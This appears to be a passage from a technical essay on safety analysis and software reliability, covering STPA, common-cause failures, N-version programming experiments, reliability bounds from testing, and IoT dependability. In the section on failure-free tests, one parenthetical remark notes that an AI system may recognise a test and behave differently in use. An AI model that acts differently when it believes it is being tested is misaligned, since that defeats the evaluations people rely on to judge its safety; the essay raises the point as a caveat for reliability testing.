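First, the analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is serious harm to a patient, and one hazard is that somebody who urgently needs a doctor stays at home.

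Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The program controls arrivals by sending messages and gets information about the queue from the receptionist's log. The manager controls the program by setting the longest acceptable wait.

They then examine each command for four ways of being unsafe. For the message "come later", these could be:

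- The program does not send it, and vulnerable patients sit for hours in a room full of people with influenza.
- The program sends it to a patient with chest pain.
- The program sends it too late, when the patient has already left home.
- The program leaves the instruction in force for too long, after the queue has gone.

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. The program might leave the message in force too long because the receptionist updates the log in batches and the program therefore still counts patients who have gone home. In this scenario, the program, the log and the messaging system all work as designed. The practice could require the receptionist to record departures immediately, or make the program cancel the message when the log has not changed for ten minutes. It could also exempt anyone who reports an urgent symptom.

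One of Leveson's favourite examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. JPL's review board found that the most probable cause was a misread signal. Engineers knew that the sensors in the lander's legs could produce a brief signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software probably stored this signal as a sign of touchdown, then shut down the engines when it began checking for touchdown about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and engines behaved as expected, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the brief signal.

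This is why Leveson separates safety from reliability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A messaging program that always follows its specification is reliable, but it is unsafe if the specification sends patients with chest pain home. If the program often crashes and the practice then admits everyone in the usual way, it is unreliable but may be fairly safe.

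The distinction also matters for Ören and Yilmaz's scheme. Ören and colleagues present the study of failures as a way to assure reliability. That suits a program that calculates queues, but an analyst worried about patients also has to ask what harm a correct calculation could do.

### Comparing the methods

Leveson and John Thomas write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that STPA has found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many others. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner tested a related claim in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015). They had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system. They compared the software safety requirements the students derived, the time the students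 took, and how easy each method was to understand and use.

The methods showed no statistically significant difference in how applicable, understandable or easy to use the students found them. They did differ significantly in effectiveness and efficiency. With STPA, the students identified more kinds of software safety requirement but needed more time.

The result is modest evidence for using STPA to find software requirements. The participants were students with little or no experience of hazard analysis, and experts in FMEA might have done better with it. More requirements do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, since some of the additional ones might be unimportant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have developed software to support STPA, so a replication by a team with no stake in the method would be valuable.

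However, the later *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid frontal collisions and concluded that the results were similar. It covered only one system, so it cannot settle the question either. For a simulation study, the sensible choice probably depends on the outcome people fear. FMEA is adequate for finding weak steps in data handling, while STPA makes more sense once a model's output triggers actions that nobody checks.

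### Is failure avoidance only risk management?

A sceptic could object that Ören and Yilmaz's failure avoidance is only a new name for risk management. Risk managers also identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and decide what to do about it. Balci had already included risk management among the processes of a mature organisation, as part of quality assurance.

The classification by Avizienis and colleagues gives the sceptic more support. They divide the means of achieving dependability into four categories, and the clinic study has an example of each.

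| Means | Aim | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keep faults from getting in | The input form shows the units of every quantity |
| Fault removal | Find faults and correct them | The tester compares the program with an exact answer |
| Fault tolerance | Avoid failures although faults are present | The program switches to a simulation when the formula does not apply |
| Fault forecasting | Estimate the faults that exist, those to come and their consequences | The analysts carry out an FMEA |

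In this classification, fault removal includes verification and the kind of validation in which people check the specification itself. Failure avoidance falls under several rows rather than one of its own. Identifying ways to fail is mostly forecasting, removing causes is prevention or removal, and blocking the effects of the remaining causes is tolerance. Avizienis and colleagues use a similar term, "fault avoidance", for prevention and removal together. Their term is narrower than failure avoidance because it leaves out designs that keep working when a fault is present.

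Defenders of failure avoidance might reply that a study can fail without any fault in the program or the model, for example when a manager applies a sound model to an influenza week. But Avizienis and colleagues count human mistakes in using a system as faults, so their classification can include the manager's mistake. A badly worded study question fits less well because the classification was designed for computing systems, though one could treat the wording as a fault in the specification.

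The objection therefore seems right about the methods, which came from safety and dependability engineering. Failure avoidance still differs from much of verification and validation in where people begin. Someone verifying the formula may stop after checking that it gives 30 minutes at 10 arrivals an hour, while someone who begins with a waiting room full of sick people is more likely to try 13 arrivals an hour. But a good risk manager would also try 13, so the difference is whether an organisation asks such questions, whatever it calls the activity.

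Researchers could test whether failure avoidance deserves separate treatment from quality assurance by giving two groups of analysts the same flawed studies. Both groups would work through a quality checklist, but one would also carry out a hazard analysis while the other spent the same extra time on the checklist. If the hazard analysts found more of the serious flaws, the analysis would have been worth the extra time. Longo and Ören's list of extensions for a port does not provide this evidence, because it is not compared with what an ordinary quality review would have suggested.

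## How much protection several safeguards give together

In the clinic's fault tree, comparing the prediction with the records gave no protection when both came from the same incomplete log. The value of an extra safeguard depends on how many faults it catches that the others miss, and its success rate when used alone can be a poor guide to that.

### Three checks with a shared blind spot

Suppose an organisation's simulation studies contain 1,000 faults, and it applies three checks that each miss 10% of faults. If the checks are independent, a fault that one check misses is no harder than any other for the next check to catch. The first check misses 100 faults, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses 1. Together, the three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the faults.

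Now suppose all three checks share a blind spot that accounts for half of each check's misses. Each check alone still misses 100 faults, but 50 of these are the same for all three. Each check also independently misses 50 of the other 950 faults, or 1 in 19, so an average of 950/19³, or about 0.14, of those faults get past all three. In total, about 50.1 faults remain, or 5%, about 50 times as many as with independent checks.

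| Number of checks | Faults left if the checks are independent | Faults left with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

A fourth check with the same blind spot would add almost no protection. A cruder check that missed 30% of faults but did not share the blind spot would reduce the 50 missed faults to 15. Each check has a 90% success rate in both columns, so the organisation cannot use those rates to tell which column applies to it. It would have to record which faults each check missed.

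When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In a simulation study, the likely causes include:

- **A mistaken specification.** If the clinic's written description has the wrong distribution of consultation lengths, the programmer, the tester and the code inspectors will all check against the same mistake.
- **Shared data.** An analyst may build the model from the receptionist's log and then validate it against the same log.
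- **Shared training.** An analyst and an outside reviewer who both learnt to look for long-run averages may both forget that the clinic starts each morning empty.
- **Identical equipment.** Ariane 5's two measuring units ran the same software, so the standby could not take over from the active unit.

Verification, validation, quality assurance and failure avoidance often rely on the same documents, records and people. Multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent would therefore exaggerate the protection they give.

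### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program separately from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some supporters concluded that each program would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

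Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven of their students, at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had improved after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

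Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such shared failures. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

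About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from both universities shared failures, so contact between classmates is an unlikely explanation.

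Voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written almost five years later, Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of about 700 per million cases for one program and 40 per million for a majority of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the majority's rate would have been one or two per million, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

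### The dispute over the experiment

The reply responded to Algirdas Avizienis, co-author of the dependability taxonomy, and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, the critics argue that students had written small programs as a class assignment without a rigorous method, and that a better process would have removed most of the faults. They also cite their own experiment, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance and only two of those faults were identical.

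Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their short specification also left programmers freer to choose different designs, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms. On the 82 faults, they replied that independence depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which two quite different faults can cause. UCLA had published no test for such shared failures.

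Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group analysed 20 programs developed with a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has failed. That is true of a system that has to keep working, but some systems can safely stop. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. In such a system, the dangerous cases are those in which both programs give the same wrong answer, which are a subset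 of the cases Knight and Leveson counted.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it cannot provide a correction factor for other systems. They said the result might not extend to other programs.

Cost used to limit N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that large language models can write them cheaply. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because they all come from the same training. Researchers could test this by counting joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did.

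### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains this with a function θ(*x*), the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails.

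If two programmers work independently, the probability that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². The probability that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ², and by the definition of variance:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

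In both cases below, the average program fails on 1% of inputs. In the second case, all the failures are on a hard 2% of inputs, where half of the programs fail.

| Difficulty of the inputs | One program fails | Both of two programs fail | A majority of three programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Failures only on the hard 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the second case, voting among three programs gives no benefit. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, a majority of three would fail on them about 65% of the time, so voting would make the system worse.

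The same reasoning applies to people checking a study, since two inspectors who read the clinic's code will probably both find the obscure parts hard. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other. In principle, such a pair could fail together less often than independent programs would. This is a reason to combine a code inspection with a very different check, such as timing real consultations, rather than with another inspection.

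### What failure-free tests show

Engineers cannot simply multiply failure rates, so they may want to test the whole system and measure its failure rate directly. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This probability is about 5% when *np* = 3.

If *p* were greater than 3/*n*, the testers would therefore have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They saw none, so they can take 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on *p*. If the clinic's text-messaging program handles 3,000 simulated mornings without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate could be much lower, even zero.

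The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that nobody changes the program, and that the testers recognise every failure. The trials must also be representative, which means that conditions occur in them as often as they will in use. (The system must behave the same way in both, which is doubtful for an AI system that can recognise a test.)

Suppose 1% of real mornings fall in an influenza epidemic, the program fails on every one of them, and the 3,000 simulated mornings include none. The program's real failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the supposed upper bound of 0.1%. A simulation with the right proportion of epidemic mornings would include 30 of them. Even if the program succeeded on all 30, that would support an upper bound of only 10% on its failure rate during epidemics. A practice that is mainly worried about epidemics should simulate far more of these mornings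 and report that result separately.

Knight and Leveson's million test cases were all unusual radar events. They estimate that if such an event happens every ten minutes, the tests represent about 20 years of operation. Leaving out uneventful periods saves much testing time, but the number of years the tests represent depends on how often unusual events occur.

### Failure rates too low to test

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. If it runs for *t* hours without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*t* per hour. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they need about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would take 340 years.

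Civil aviation sets this limit for catastrophic failure conditions in airliners, and it is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that if a system just met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

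In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the obvious ways to avoid such long tests. The first is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as its developers remove faults. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as developers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of them would take an average of 340,000 years of testing.

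Butler and Finelli next consider N-version programming. Suppose three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, at least two fail on the same run about once in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that the probability of such a failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

Testing for independence leads back to the original problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If two of them failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together a thousand times as often, once in 10 million hours, engineers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence in moderately reliable programs, but no practical experiment can confirm it in extremely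 reliable ones.

Butler and Finelli assume that the failure rate stays constant and that tests take about as long as real operation. They acknowledge that a system with one input a day could be tested in only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But this does not help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer starts with no view, the probability that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

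A stronger prior belief would shorten the test, but that belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider the developer's record. If ten earlier systems all met their targets, an observer who started with no view should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. This assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and 11 in 12 is still far from near-certainty. They also consider mathematical proof, but a proof can contain mistakes and applies only to a formal description. Combining several sources of evidence helps, but in their judgement not nearly enough to reach one in a billion.

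### Starting from partial confidence

An assessor who has read a program's proofs and design records knows something about its reliability, but may be unable to justify a full prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed an early version. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for predicting whether software will handle its next *m* demands correctly.

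Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a small program never fails, but has no view on how often it would fail if it had a fault. The program then handles 1,000 test demands correctly. If it does have a fault, the worst case is that it fails about once in 1,000 demands, because a program that failed once in ten would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one that failed once in a million would add little risk.

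With a failure rate of *p* in the faulty case, the probability of failure on the next demand is:

0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*)^1000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)^1000)

The worst-case figure is about 1 in 25,000. An observer who started with no view would get about 1 in 1,000, so partial confidence lowers the figure by a factor of 25. But it still falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so reaching one in a billion would take about 39 million tests.

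The method gives a probability of at least 90% that the program will handle the next billion demands without failure, while an observer with no initial view would put it at about one in a million. Almost all of this difference comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. The method makes good use of that confidence but does not show whether it is justified. An assessor who relied on a mistaken specification would start with too much confidence, and the conservative calculation would not correct for it.

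The calculation also assumes that failures on different demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results showing that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to make conservative claims without this assumption.

### A backup that may be perfect

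Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains why the system's arrangement makes the arithmetic simple. The system is safe if either of its two programs works. One is complex and does the main job, and the other is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

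Suppose the main program fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The system can fail only if the main program fails and the backup is imperfect, which has a probability of at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the input, so an input that is hard for the main program doesn't make the backup more likely to be imperfect.

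But an assessor does not know either figure exactly, and the doubts about them may be linked. At the clinic, a short backup program could block any "come later" message to a patient who reports an urgent symptom. If the specification leaves chest pain off the list of urgent symptoms, the main program and the backup are probably both wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their 20-year retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also see value in estimating the probability of perfection. They complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. An assessor would need this kind of evidence to justify a figure such as 1%.

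They also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed number. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Cheaper computers now allow much longer simulated tests. But as the number of tests grows, more of the remaining doubt is about whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that checks the results detects every failure.

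Engineers can also design the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software. In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure, and testing on that scale is feasible for many shutdown systems. Separate safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection, and engineers still have to look for causes that could disable these safeguards along with the software.

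## Extending the four activities to the Internet of Things

Engineers who check a simulation can usually leave it unchanged until they finish, but they can rarely do this with the Internet of Things (IoT). The IoT consists of objects and machines, such as thermostats, door locks, pet feeders and factory equipment, that have sensors or motors and exchange data over a network. In a typical smart home, sensors send readings to a hub. Small programs called apps, which often run on a supplier's remote servers (the cloud), decide what to do and send commands to actuators, the devices that do something physical, such as closing a valve.

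Suppose the practice equips the clinic with smoke sensors, a smart lock and a patient counter on the front door. This system is harder to check than the clinic's simulation for several reasons:

- Devices join and leave, so the system that somebody tested in May may not exist in June.
- Suppliers change the software after they have sold the device.
- The parts come from different suppliers, and often nobody has written a specification for the whole.
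- Sensors drift as they age, and their batteries run down.
- Attackers can falsify readings or jam radio signals.
- The output acts directly on the world. A manager can question a surprising average wait, but nobody reviews a command before the lock turns.

### Apps that conflict with each other

A home can be dangerous even if every app in it meets its own specification. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a fire app that opens a water valve for the sprinklers when there is smoke and heat, and a leak app that closes the main valve when a floor sensor gets wet. In a fire, the sprinklers wet the floor and the leak app cuts off their water.

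Soteria is a tool that finds such conflicts among apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home-automation platform. It works in four steps:

1. It translates each app's code into a simpler form that lists the devices, the events the app responds to and the actions it takes.
2. It builds a model whose states are combinations of device readings and settings. A floor sensor (wet or dry) and a valve (open or closed) give four states, and events move the model from one to another.
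3. It merges the models of apps that an owner might install together.
4. A model checker searches the merged model for a sequence of events that violates a stated property, such as "the sprinklers run when there is a fire".

Celik and his co-authors tested 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated a property on their own. The researchers also examined 28 groups of apps, and three of these groups produced 11 violations that no app had shown alone.

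Some of the violations were useful. The researchers described the nine apps on a SmartThings forum and got eight replies. One app sounds an alarm when a flood sensor is dry, and a user said this told him when to water his Christmas tree. Another switches lights on and off in an empty house, which could make burglars think somebody is home. The tool had correctly verified the apps against the list of properties, but only the users could judge whether the properties suited their homes.

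*IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) also looked for problems caused by badly configured apps and failed devices. It checked 150 SmartThings apps against 45 properties and found 147 violations. Of these, 38 appeared when the researchers configured the apps, 97 when seven student volunteers did, and 12 when the researchers simulated device or communication failures. One app can control either a heater or an air conditioner, but five of the seven students thought it was meant to control both, and with their settings it turned on both at once.

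In one case, a violation required four apps. Two turned off the lights at night, a third responded by changing the home to its night mode, and the fourth unlocked the front door whenever the mode changed. Some tools check apps only in pairs and can miss such chains. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes one such tool, IoTCheck. Checking larger groups is much more work, because 30 apps form 435 pairs but 27,405 groups of four.

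IotSan can handle about 30 apps, and its running time grows steeply with the number of consecutive events it considers. With five apps and ten devices, it took 7 seconds for six events and over 23 hours for eleven. It saves memory by storing states approximately, so it may miss a violation.

Later tools pay more attention to physical links between devices. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that passes a motion sensor in the hall. One rule treats the movement as a person's, and another unlocks the front door when somebody is present. The problem cannot be found from the text of the rules alone, because nothing in it links the vacuum cleaner to the sensor.

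Their tool records such physical effects as links in a graph of the home's devices and rules. A large language model uses the graph to find conflicts and suggest repairs, which a user must approve. The team tested it on 203 rules in 70 apartments and calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of conflicts found. The language model scored 0.59 alone, 0.79 with the graph, and 0.95 when its instructions also included solved examples.

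The graph clearly helped on this testbed, which the team built itself. But the tool can follow only the links that somebody has entered. For example, if the graph includes the vacuum cleaner but not the cat, the tool will miss the possibility that the cat could unlock the door.

These studies show that dangerous combinations exist and that tools can find many of them before anyone installs the apps. They do not measure how common the combinations are in real homes, because researchers and volunteers chose most of the configurations.

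### Validating a system that keeps changing

Engineers need a testbed where they run real devices together to find out, for example, whether a smoke sensor responds when smoke has to pass under a closed door, because model checking cannot establish this. Hagar (2022), in *Testing IoT Systems Using V&V, Security Hacks, & Data Analytics*, advises testers to include the local network and the cloud as well as the device. The solar panels on his own house report their output over the mobile network, and he had trouble with them because the supplier had not tested that connection. For larger systems, he points to "test cities", where organisations assess many connected devices together.

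Testers can also simulate the people who use a system. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) tests ten smart-home rules with language models that imitate residents, because random inputs may not resemble what people do at home. It uses fairly old models, Vicuna and Llama 2, but the approach would work with newer ones. If a simulated resident triggers a dangerous combination of rules, the fault is real even if the resident is not very lifelike. But to estimate how often real residents would trigger it, testers need evidence that the simulated ones behave like them.

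A digital twin can help people monitor and control a system in use. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual representation that receives data from its physical counterpart, makes predictions and informs decisions. It concludes that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification must continue as long as the twin or its counterpart changes, and that existing simulation methods do not fully cover this. Its chapter *The Digital Twin Landscape* lists changes that affect earlier checks, including wear in the physical system, new sensors, lost data sources and new questions that the twin is used to answer.

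The chapter describes the two-way flow between the twin and its counterpart as the most important difference from ordinary simulation. This flow complicates validation. Suppose the clinic's twin predicts a 60-minute wait and texts patients to come later, and the actual wait is 25 minutes. The prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the messages shortened the wait. To find out, the clinic could compare similar mornings with and without messages, or have the twin also predict the wait with the messages taken into account.

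Automatic updating can also hide a faulty sensor. Suppose 10 patients still arrive every hour, but the door counter starts to miss one in ten. The twin updates its arrival rate to 9, so its predicted arrivals match the counter's figures. It then uses the formula from queueing theory to predict an average of 20 minutes at the clinic, when the true average is 30. More data from the counter would only reinforce the error, so the practice needs a separate measurement, such as timing some of the visits.

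Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, demonstrate continual validation on a laboratory crane about 70 centimetres wide. The crane moves a small container back and forth, as a port crane does. Their method treats each move as an experiment:

1. The controller uses the twin's model to plan a path that leaves the container swinging as little as possible.
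2. The crane follows the path while its sensors record the movement, and the twin simulates the same move.
3. A program calculates measures of the difference, such as the root mean square error, and compares them with acceptable values.
4. If the difference is too large, the program re-estimates the model's parameters from past data.

Re-estimation works only if the same equations still describe the crane. If somebody has changed the crane's structure, the engineers need a new model, which the method does not provide. The crane must also keep working, so the engineers cannot choose moves that would test the model thoroughly. They can test it only in the conditions in which the crane operates, which cover only part of the model's intended range.

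Mertens and Denil choose a measure of difference by introducing simulated faults of various sizes and seeing how strongly each measure responds. They acknowledge that this covers only faults they can foresee. A large difference also does not show whether the problem is in the twin, the crane or a sensor.

This is a useful demonstration, but a port crane is subject to wind, wear and different operators. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) reports that earlier reviews offer limited evidence on how to build continual validation into automatic operation. It recommends validating the twin before an update, to decide whether one is needed, and again afterwards, to check that the update helped. This is difficult in practice because the true values needed for comparison may not be available until operators pause the system.

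### Updates and vulnerabilities

If a building has 20 connected devices and each is updated four times a year, one of them changes every four or five days on average. Nobody is likely to repeat a full set of tests that often. Quality assurance therefore needs a procedure for choosing which tests to repeat after each change, and a way to undo an update that causes trouble. In January 2016, a bug in Nest's connected thermostats left some owners without heating, and the company blamed a software update from the previous month.

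But withholding updates leaves known security weaknesses in place. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for handling such weaknesses in "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices. The EU published the Act in November 2024. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the rules for bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026 and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

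Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notification. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the website through which manufacturers send these reports to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

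From December 2027, manufacturers must also design products to be secure by default, keep their risk assessments up to date and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that a cloud service counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. If customers control a device through the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer must therefore check those servers as well as the device.

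The reporting duties are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce attacks. They apply to products already on the market, but the main duties will apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it. The exemptions include medical devices and motor vehicles.

The Act's duties also apply to individual products, but the fire and leak apps can conflict even if neither has a security weakness. Hagar observes that manufacturers may think their responsibility ends where the device connects to the network, which leaves the owner to deal with the rest. He suggests that suppliers at least disclose how far their testing went. A buyer who knew that a supplier had tested a smoke alarm only on its own could arrange a test of the whole system.

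### Three sensors and one gateway

Suppose the clinic's fire alarm has three smoke sensors and sounds only if at least two detect smoke, so that burnt toast near one of them does not empty the building. Each sensor has a 1% chance of failing to respond to a real fire. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or three fail together is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

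But all three sensors reach the siren through one gateway, a box that relays their signals, and the gateway is out of order 0.5% of the time. The alarm works only if the gateway and at least two sensors work, so the probability that it fails is:

1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.000298) = 0.0053, or about 0.53%

The gateway is a common cause of failure for all three sensors, and it is down in about 94% of alarm failures. The following table compares ways to improve the system. The monitoring row assumes that the gateway's 44 hours of downtime each year consist of four 11-hour outages, and that an alert would let staff end each one within an hour.

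| Change | Probability that the alarm fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.53% |
| Add a fourth sensor, with two still needed | 0.50% |
| Add a second gateway that fails independently | 0.03% |
| Add a second gateway, but a tenth of each gateway's failures affect both | 0.08% |
| Monitor the gateway and repair it within an hour | 0.08% |
| Let the sensors sound the siren without the gateway | 0.03% |

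A fourth sensor would barely help. Connecting the sensors directly to the siren is an example of local operation, in which the essential function does not depend on the network. If the gateway then failed, the practice would lose only extras such as a message to the manager's phone. The 0.03% figure still holds only if the sensors fail independently, which is doubtful if somebody fitted all their batteries on the same day.

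### The Petnet outage

In 2016, Petnet, which sold connected pet feeders, had an outage much like the gateway failure. *How to ensure dependability of smart, connected products* (Moul, 2016) reproduces Petnet's statement. Servers run by another company had failed, and for about eight hours some 10% of customers could not feed their pets remotely or change feeding schedules. The Daily Mail reported that feeders had failed to dispense meals, but Petnet's statement mentioned only the remote functions, so it is unclear how many feeders kept to their existing schedules.

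A second motor in each feeder would not have helped, because the affected feeders all depended on the same servers. The obvious remedy is for each feeder to store its schedule and follow it without a connection. The pet would still eat during an outage, although the owner could not change mealtimes.

Average connection time would have hidden the problem. A feeder that loses its connection for eight hours once a year is connected 99.9% of the time, but a cat that needs a meal with its insulin can come to harm in those eight hours. A requirement based on the intended use would limit how long a pet can go without food.

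Petnet also said it had prepared a solution before the servers failed but had not finished testing it. If so, its engineers had identified the danger but not yet blocked it, so their failure avoidance was incomplete. The company added that two new fail-safes made a repeat "virtually impossible". Some of its later feeders went offline for about a week in February 2020.

### Safe defaults and runtime monitoring

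Designers need to decide in advance what a device should do when it loses its connection or receives doubtful data. The International Telecommunication Union's collection *Unleashing the potential of the Internet of Things* includes a 2013 recommendation on checking automatic decisions before machines carry them out. If a check fails, the machine takes a safe action or none. In one example, a fire system locks doors and windows to keep air from the flames, but this could trap people inside. The recommendation therefore calls for movement sensors in the rooms and for sensors that stop an automatic door from crushing somebody.

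Doing nothing is a safe default for a rescue robot that lacks the power to lift a piece of wreckage, but not for a pet feeder. The safe default for a door lock depends on the situation, because the clinic wants the door to keep burglars out at night and let people out in a fire. A mechanical handle on the inside does both without any software.

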